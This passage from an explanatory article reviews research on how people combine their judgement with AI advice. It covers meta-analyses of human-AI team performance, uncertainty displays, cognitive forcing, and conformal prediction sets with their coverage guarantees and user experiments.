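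The same kind of highlight helped little with the book reviews. A sentence that names Einstein's birthplace answers the question regardless of the rest of the article, but one enthusiastic sentence doesn't show that a review is positive overall, because the next paragraph may be critical. Many questions people ask a chatbot are more like the review. If someone asks whether a drug is safe during pregnancy and the chatbot quotes one reassuring study, she can confirm that the study exists and was quoted accurately, but she doesn't know how many other studies found a risk.

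Software can check whether a quotation appears in the source, but the reader has to check whether the source is about the same drug at the same dose, and whether its publisher is reliable. If the chatbot gives only a link to a 40-page document, checking may take longer than finding the answer another way. Printing the relevant sentence beside the answer greatly reduces that effort, but also makes it easier to read the sentence out of context.

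### A hundred experiments combined

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It kept 74 of 5,126 papers, those that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. These papers yielded 370 effect sizes, measured with Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

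People did considerably better with an AI than without one (*g* = 0.64). But people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The average conceals large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | People and AI together, compared with the better of the two (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
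| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI more accurate than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People more accurate than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The difference between choosing and creating was statistically significant, although the gain for creating was not, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI. A person can decide what a text should say and leave the routine passages to the AI. In most experiments on choosing, the person and the AI both answered the whole question, and the person then made the final decision.

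Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference to the results. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should perhaps study them less and pay more attention to how people and AI divide the work. That may go too far. If most of the explanations in these experiments didn't let people check the answer, as Fok and Weld argue, their average effect would be close to zero even if the few others worked well.

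The comparison with the better partner is also stricter than many users need. A hospital can't let a translation system work alone if the law requires human review, so it may care more about whether the reviewer does better with the system than without it. And the meta-analysis excludes tasks that neither partner could do alone, because it requires a separate score for each.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The pattern was similar. People did better with the AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the two together did worse than the better of them alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. In published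 experiments, at least, better AI systems have not eliminated the problem.

AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a second AI model check more. They warn that this model may make the same mistakes as the agents. It would be safer to treat the exact figures as provisional until outsiders have checked a larger sample.

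### When the AI is the stronger partner

In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from an AI that gave explanations (*p* = 0.002), which seems to contradict the earlier finding. But the gain is measured against people working without an AI, so explanations could increase it merely by making people agree with the AI more often.

Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 80% of its answers, whether right or wrong. These people will be right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If an explanation persuades them to accept 90% of its right and wrong answers alike, their accuracy rises to 82%, though they are no better at recognising errors. Accepting every answer would raise it to 90%. This example doesn't prove that the explanations in the 2026 analysis worked only by persuasion. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory, and experiments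 with explanations may differ from the others in ways that also affect the result.

An earlier experiment, described in the 2024 meta-analysis, shows how much a person's own ability matters. The same kind of participants used the same interface for several tasks, and the AI's accuracy was always 73%. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI achieved by itself. Someone who knows birds can probably often see when the AI has named the wrong one, but someone who is almost guessing about reviews has no good basis for overruling it.

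This also raises a problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Fok and Weld point out that people can't know at the time which answers are right. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts one of the AI's rare wrong answers, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, even though accepting it was the sensible choice. Fok and Weld would instead call it appropriate to accept an answer whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knows.

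A user can know when an AI is likely to be wrong, as well as how accurate it is on average. A photographer may trust her camera's automatic exposure in general but override it in snow, where she knows it often goes wrong. A second channel could give that kind of knowledge to people who haven't had time to learn it from experience.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested such a channel with 272 people. Participants saw a table of facts about a person from a census survey, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups also saw the answer of an AI that was right about 80% of the time.

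The researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict which of the AI's answers would be wrong. This model sorted the people those answers were about into groups with similar characteristics. For each person, one set of participants saw how often the AI was right about that person's group, for example 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%. Another set saw the AI's confidence in the particular answer.

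| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer, after being told that it is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 82.5% |
| AI's answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without an AI, with about two more right answers out of 40. Both groups also did slightly better than the AI, which got 32 right. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy helped very little, presumably because people can't work out from a general figure which eight answers are wrong.

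The researchers chose those eight errors so that the confidence and the accuracy for similar people were both below 80% on four of them, as they should be for a doubtful answer, and both misleadingly high on the other four. When the figures were low, the odds that participants accepted the wrong answer were about 40% lower with the confidence score, and 45% lower with the accuracy for similar people, than for participants who saw only the AI's answer. When the figures were high, the odds were 2.8 times as great with the confidence score and 1.9 times as great with the accuracy for similar people.

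So people did follow the second channel, and it misled them when it was wrong. Behzad and colleagues conclude that describing the AI's strengths and weaknesses leads to slightly better judgement than showing its confidence, but the differences between these two groups were not significant, and the confidence group had the higher score. How much either channel helps in practice depends on what share of the AI's errors come with a high confidence score. In this experiment the share was half, by design, compared with one in eight in the experiment with beer and book reviews.

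### Two suggestions instead of one

An AI can also show its uncertainty by giving its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on the questions that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident about. They also tried splitting each question into subtasks. GPT-5-mini answered the subtasks, passed those with a confidence below 0.8 to a person, and combined the results into a final answer.

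The participants were not experts, but they could search the internet. For the five question-answering tasks, the table shows how many questions the majority got right when several people answered each one.

| Task | Questions | People alone | With two suggestions | With subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Questions about long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
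| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 34 | 34 | 36 | 32 |

Overall, the two suggestions made no difference to the majority's answers, but they did help individuals, who gave the right answer about 33% of the time with suggestions and 25% without. A majority vote already removes many individual mistakes, as long as people make different ones. When everyone sees the same two suggestions, more people are likely to make the same mistake.

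The suggestions helped most with long stories, perhaps because a reader who has missed a detail can check for it more easily once she has a specific answer in mind. The suggestions did the most harm when people looked up facts. In the larger set from which these questions come, people got eight lookup questions out of 30 right on their own but wrong when they saw the suggestions, both of which were wrong. They could have searched for the facts themselves, but a ready-made answer may have seemed good enough.

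Xu and colleagues also report anchoring, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever one sees first. On at most seven reasoning and science questions, people failed to choose the right answer even though it was one of the AI's two suggestions, often the second. Anchoring is plausible, but that is too few questions to show how strong it was. Swapping the order of the suggestions for half of the participants would be a simple test.

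Splitting questions into subtasks worked best for looking up facts, where about half of the subtasks went to people. For example, a question about who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born splits into two separate searches. This was the only sizeable task on which people and AI together did better than either alone, and the difference was two questions. Subtasks also succeeded with long stories, but people contributed almost nothing there. The AI answered 99.5% of those subtasks itself, and the final score was the same as the AI's alone.

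On GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the number of right answers fell from six to one. Most of the wrong answers were to questions that required combining several technical constraints, so solving the parts separately was not enough. On some questions, the AI was highly confident about every part, passed nothing to a person and still got the final answer wrong. People's score without the subtasks may have been inflated, which would exaggerate the drop. By mistake, the right answer was always the first option in this task, and people chose the first option 38% of the time, compared with 21% in other multiple-choice tasks.

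### Making people think first

If people stop thinking when they see an answer, a designer can delay showing it. Methods that make people think before they accept an AI's advice are called cognitive forcing. The system might ask for the user's own answer first, or show the AI's advice only after a pause. It could also list the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance.

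The reviews experiment gives a little indirect support for this. In the two review tasks, the AI's highlights were in the text that participants had to read, so it was hard to form an independent opinion. For the LSAT questions, the AI's advice was in a separate panel, and more people said they had made their own decision first and then used the AI to check it. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the layout may not explain this difference.

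According to Fok and Weld, forcing can increase accuracy, but it slows people down, takes more mental effort and leaves them less satisfied. Someone who must answer every question before she sees the AI's answer also saves no time by using it. She may not want to do this for routine questions, and a company that sells the system has little reason to make her. Asking for her own answer only when the AI's confidence is low would reduce the effort, but would leave her unprotected against errors the AI makes with high confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing an explanation only when the AI disagrees with the person's first answer, which would at least save her from reading reasons for something she already believes.

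The hospital experiment with backtranslations and the one with Covid-19 guidance both used a form of forcing, because everyone judged each translation before seeing an aid. The aids might work less well in ordinary use, where people would see them immediately. However, forcing requires people to have something to think about, and the physicians had very little until they saw the backtranslation.

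## A short list of answers with a guaranteed error rate

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people always saw two suggestions, whether GPT-5-mini had two plausible answers or ten. A list is more informative if its length varies with the generator's uncertainty. A single answer then indicates fairly high confidence, while six indicate lower confidence and show what else the answer could be. Researchers call such a list a prediction set, and coverage is how often these sets contain the right answer. Conformal prediction is a method for building prediction sets with a coverage that the designer chooses in advance, such as 90%. HEAR's menus of three suggestions had no such guarantee, and neither did the merged image descriptions in which several models disagreed.

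### How to build the list

Suppose the recipe app has to decide whether a handwritten unit is "teaspoon", "tablespoon" or "cup". Its developer first collects 99 units from other recipe cards and finds out the right reading of each. She scores each one as 1 minus the probability the app gave to the right reading. A high score means the app rated the right reading as unlikely.

She then chooses α, the share of lists that may lack the right answer, and sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in this position, rounded up to a whole number:

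position of the cut-off = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α)

With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the app lists every reading whose score (1 minus its probability) is at most 0.85, which means every reading with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Line on the card | Teaspoon | Tablespoon | Cup | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Cup |
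| Salt | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Tablespoon, teaspoon |
| Butter | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | All three |

For the salt, the three scores are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.90, so only "cup" drops out. The app's top-ranked reading is still wrong, but the list now includes the right one too.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new unit comes from the same kind of cards as the 99 old ones, the score of its right reading is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the reading on the list. Ties can only raise this chance. The guarantee holds even if the app's probabilities are poorly calibrated. An overconfident app often gives the right reading a tiny probability, which raises the cut-off and makes the lists longer.

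The 90% is an average over all cards, so coverage can be lower on some kinds of card. If 80 of 100 cards are neat and 20 are smudged, the lists could contain the right reading for 95% of the neat cards and only 70% of the smudged ones, and the guarantee would still hold. The 90% is also an average over possible collections of examples. With a single collection of 99 examples, the long-run coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%, and with 1,000 it will usually be between about 88% and 92%. The guarantee no longer holds if the app moves on to a different kind of handwriting.

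The guarantee also doesn't specify what the cook should do with the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. A cook who sees "tablespoon, teaspoon" can't tell whether the app's probabilities were 0.60 and 0.30 or 0.84 and 0.16.

### Three answers or a varying number

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether varying the length of the list helps people. The researchers gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object photographed from an odd angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage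 of the two kinds of list and told participants what the coverage was.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the conformal sets | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Advantage of conformal sets over three answers (Cohen's *d*) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. The conformal sets did not consistently save time.

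Unlike the lists of three, conformal sets varied in length, and they were shorter on average. The largest gains came on items where the set had a single answer. This suggests that people benefited more from learning when the model's confidence was high than from seeing alternatives when it was low. When Cresswell and colleagues made the emotion sets slightly longer, to an average of 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had only one answer.

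The guarantee covers only how often the list contains the right answer, and people can still choose wrongly from it. The emotion sets contained the right answer about 92% of the time and people were right 59% of the time, so in at least roughly a third of cases they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the list. On emotions and names, they would have done better by accepting the model's top answer every time. The comparison is a little unfair to them on emotions, because the "right" answer was a label that other people had given the comment, and the model had learned from thousands of such labels.

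A guarantee that holds on average can hide poor results on particular objects. In the object task, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries and a few other things, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these objects than people with no help.

### Lists of ninety answers

A list can't get very long when there are only 10 or 20 possible answers. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used a task with 1,000 possible labels. The study recruited 600 people, each of whom labelled 16 images with no help, with the model's top answer, with its top ten, or with a conformal set built for 95% coverage. The top answer and top ten were shown with the model's confidence. Participants could also search all 1,000 labels.

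The researchers had distorted 12 of each person's 16 images with effects such as blur, frost or snow, so these no longer resembled the examples used to set the cut-off. The lists mostly kept their coverage by getting longer. For the distorted images that were hard for the model, they contained the right label 90% of the time, while the model's top ten labels included it for only 60% of one group and 20% of another.

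| Images | Average length of set | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy for the model | 17 | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| All images | – | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |

Conformal sets helped people when the model's top answer was nearly always wrong, but hindered them when it was right. When the sets averaged 91 labels, people did about as well without help.

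A user could not act on these differences, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the images by how much probability the model had given to the right label, and she doesn't know the right label. Her overall results would depend on the mix of easy and hard images. Half of the images in this experiment were hard for the model, yet the sets beat a single answer with a confidence score by only three percentage points. With a larger share of easy images, the single answer might well have done better. Each group also contained only ten images, so a few unusual ones could have changed the results in any row of the table except the last.

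Participants did not notice much difference between the three kinds of help. When asked what they would pay for the same help in another round, they offered $1.70 to $1.84 on average, about twice what it had added to their earnings.

### Forbidding answers outside the list

People in both experiments were free to ignore the list. In the study by Cresswell and colleagues, they chose from their conformal sets 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, which is close to the coverage they had been told. These rates don't show that people left the list at the right times, though matching the coverage seems sensible. Someone who can't tell which lists lack the right answer does best by always choosing from the list.

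*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared two versions of a system that gives people a short list of answers. The strict version required them to choose from the list, while the lenient version also let them click "Other" and pick any category. In the experiment, 2,751 people made 194,407 choices about noisy photographs, each of which belonged to one of 16 categories. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the model was right 84.8% of the time. The strict version gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every useful value of α.

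Letting people choose an answer outside the list can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose the lists contain the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases. Under the strict rule, a person must choose from the list, so she gets the other 100 wrong. Under the lenient rule, she might get 20 of those 100 right. But if she also leaves the list in 3% of the 900 cases where she would have chosen correctly from it, she gets 27 more wrong. To break even, she must be nine times as likely to correct a case that the list has missed as to get one wrong that it has covered. With 98% coverage, she must be 49 times as likely.

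Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give a similar explanation. In the lenient version, people found the right answer outside the list less often than they answered wrongly when it was on the list. This comparison is imperfect because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, so the strict rule would not have prevented them.

They also offer a way to choose α by trying different values on real users. They assume that a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. The designer can then infer from one choice what would have happened under many other values, and so needs far fewer trials.

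The participants had no information that the model lacked, since both saw the same noisy picture. A doctor who has examined the patient, or a cook who knows her grandmother's cakes, should correctly identify more of the cases the list misses, so the strict rule would prevent more correct answers. Apart from its effect on accuracy, the rule would require a doctor who recognises a rare disease that isn't on the list to record a diagnosis she believes is wrong, and she would probably still be responsible for it.

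*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) gives a way to estimate part of this harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. If shorter lists never confuse anyone, this happens exactly when the person knows the answer and the list omits it. A designer can therefore estimate the harm from data on people working alone, without testing the system on anyone. If people are right 76% of the time and the lists omit the correct answer at random in 10% of cases, the strict rule causes harm in 7.6% of cases. If the omissions are mostly on items that people also find hard, and people working alone are right on only 40% of the items with omissions, it causes harm in 4%.

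Nobody can check the assumption behind this estimate, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list. A weaker assumption, that shorter lists raise accuracy on average, can be tested, and results on the noisy photographs supported it except when the photographs were very easy. But it gives only a range for the harm, which in the example with random misses runs from 7.6% to 29% of cases. Straitouri and colleagues let the designer set a maximum for the harm and then find the cut-offs that stay within it. A designer who insists on little harm may have to accept a less accurate pair.

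### Separate limits for dropping and missing answers

An alternative is to restrict the AI and leave the person free. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to conversations. The person proposes a list of possible answers, the AI replies with its own list and a message, and they continue until the person stops. The method limits two errors separately. A harm error occurs when the person's list contains the right answer and the AI's reply leaves it out. A complementarity error occurs when the person's last list lacks the right answer and the AI fails to add it.

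The user sets a limit on how often each type of error can happen and can change what counts as an error. For example, she might count a harm error only if she had kept the right answer on her list for two rounds in a row.

The AI has one cut-off for answers on the person's list and another for all other answers. Suppose someone thinks a picture contains 11, 12 or 13 triangles, and the AI assigns probabilities of 0.10 to 12, 0.30 to 13, 0.40 to 14 and 0.20 to 15. With a cut-off of 0.95 for the person's answers, the AI keeps those with a probability of at least 0.05, which are 12 and 13. With a cut-off of 0.65 for the others, it needs a probability of at least 0.35, so it adds 14 and leaves out 15.

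After each case, once the right answer is known, the method adjusts each cut-off:

new cut-off = old cut-off + *s* × (*E* − limit)

*E* is 1 if the error occurred and 0 if it didn't, and *s* is the size of the step. The cut-off can't fall below 0. With a limit of 5% and a step of 0.1, an error raises the cut-off by 0.095 and a case without an error lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen of these decreases cancel one increase, so the cut-off settles where about one case in 20 has an error.

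Noorani and colleagues prove that after *T* cases, the share of cases with an error is at most the limit plus (1 + *s*)/(*s* × *T*), where *s* is the step. With a step of 0.1, the extra term is 11 percentage points after 100 cases and 1.1 points after 1,000. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this bound doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, so it still holds if people change how they use the AI. But someone has to supply the right answer after every case, which a hospital often couldn't do.

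The limits are percentages of all cases, so they allow a higher error rate among the cases where an error is possible. If a person's list contains the right answer in only 30% of cases, a 5% limit on harm errors allows the AI to drop up to one in six of those right answers. The proof also doesn't restrict the length of the AI's list, so an AI could avoid both kinds of error by listing every possible answer.

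### What happened when the limits changed

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on 50 people who counted shapes in cluttered pictures, with 20 pictures each. A participant saw a picture for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. A Gemini model that had received a very noisy copy replied with its own list. The participant then saw the picture again for half a second and revised the range, the AI replied once more, and the participant gave a final range. Each person worked with one of three versions of the AI:

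| Version | Limit on harm errors | Limit on complementarity errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

The error rates settled near their limits. The limits also changed people's final answers in the expected direction. Participants with version B abandoned right answers more often than those with version A, and those with version A recovered more missed answers than those with version C. The researchers report no statistical test of these differences, and each version had only about 17 users.

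With version A, people who had started with the right number on their list gave it up in 5.1% of cases without a harm error and 35.3% of cases with one. With version B, people who had missed the right number recovered it in 35.8% of cases when the AI's list contained it and 6.4% when it didn't.

The 35.3% probably rests on very few cases. Version A handled about 330 pictures, and 5% of those is about 17. Six out of 17 is 35.3%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 59%. These comparisons may also exaggerate the AI's influence, because the person may already have been unsure about the pictures where the AI left out the right number. The comparison between versions avoids this problem because people were assigned to them at random.

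The limits had similar effects in a larger simulation of medical diagnosis, but a language model played the doctor. It had instructions not to "stubbornly repeat" its earlier answer, and they described the AI's suggestions as informed by evidence the doctor couldn't see. A real doctor might be harder to persuade, whether the AI was right or wrong.

All of these methods need a set of possible answers, such as 16 categories or the whole numbers up to 50. A discharge instruction or a description of a living room has no such set. But a designer could build lists for the parts that do, such as the dose of a drug or the direction of a turn.
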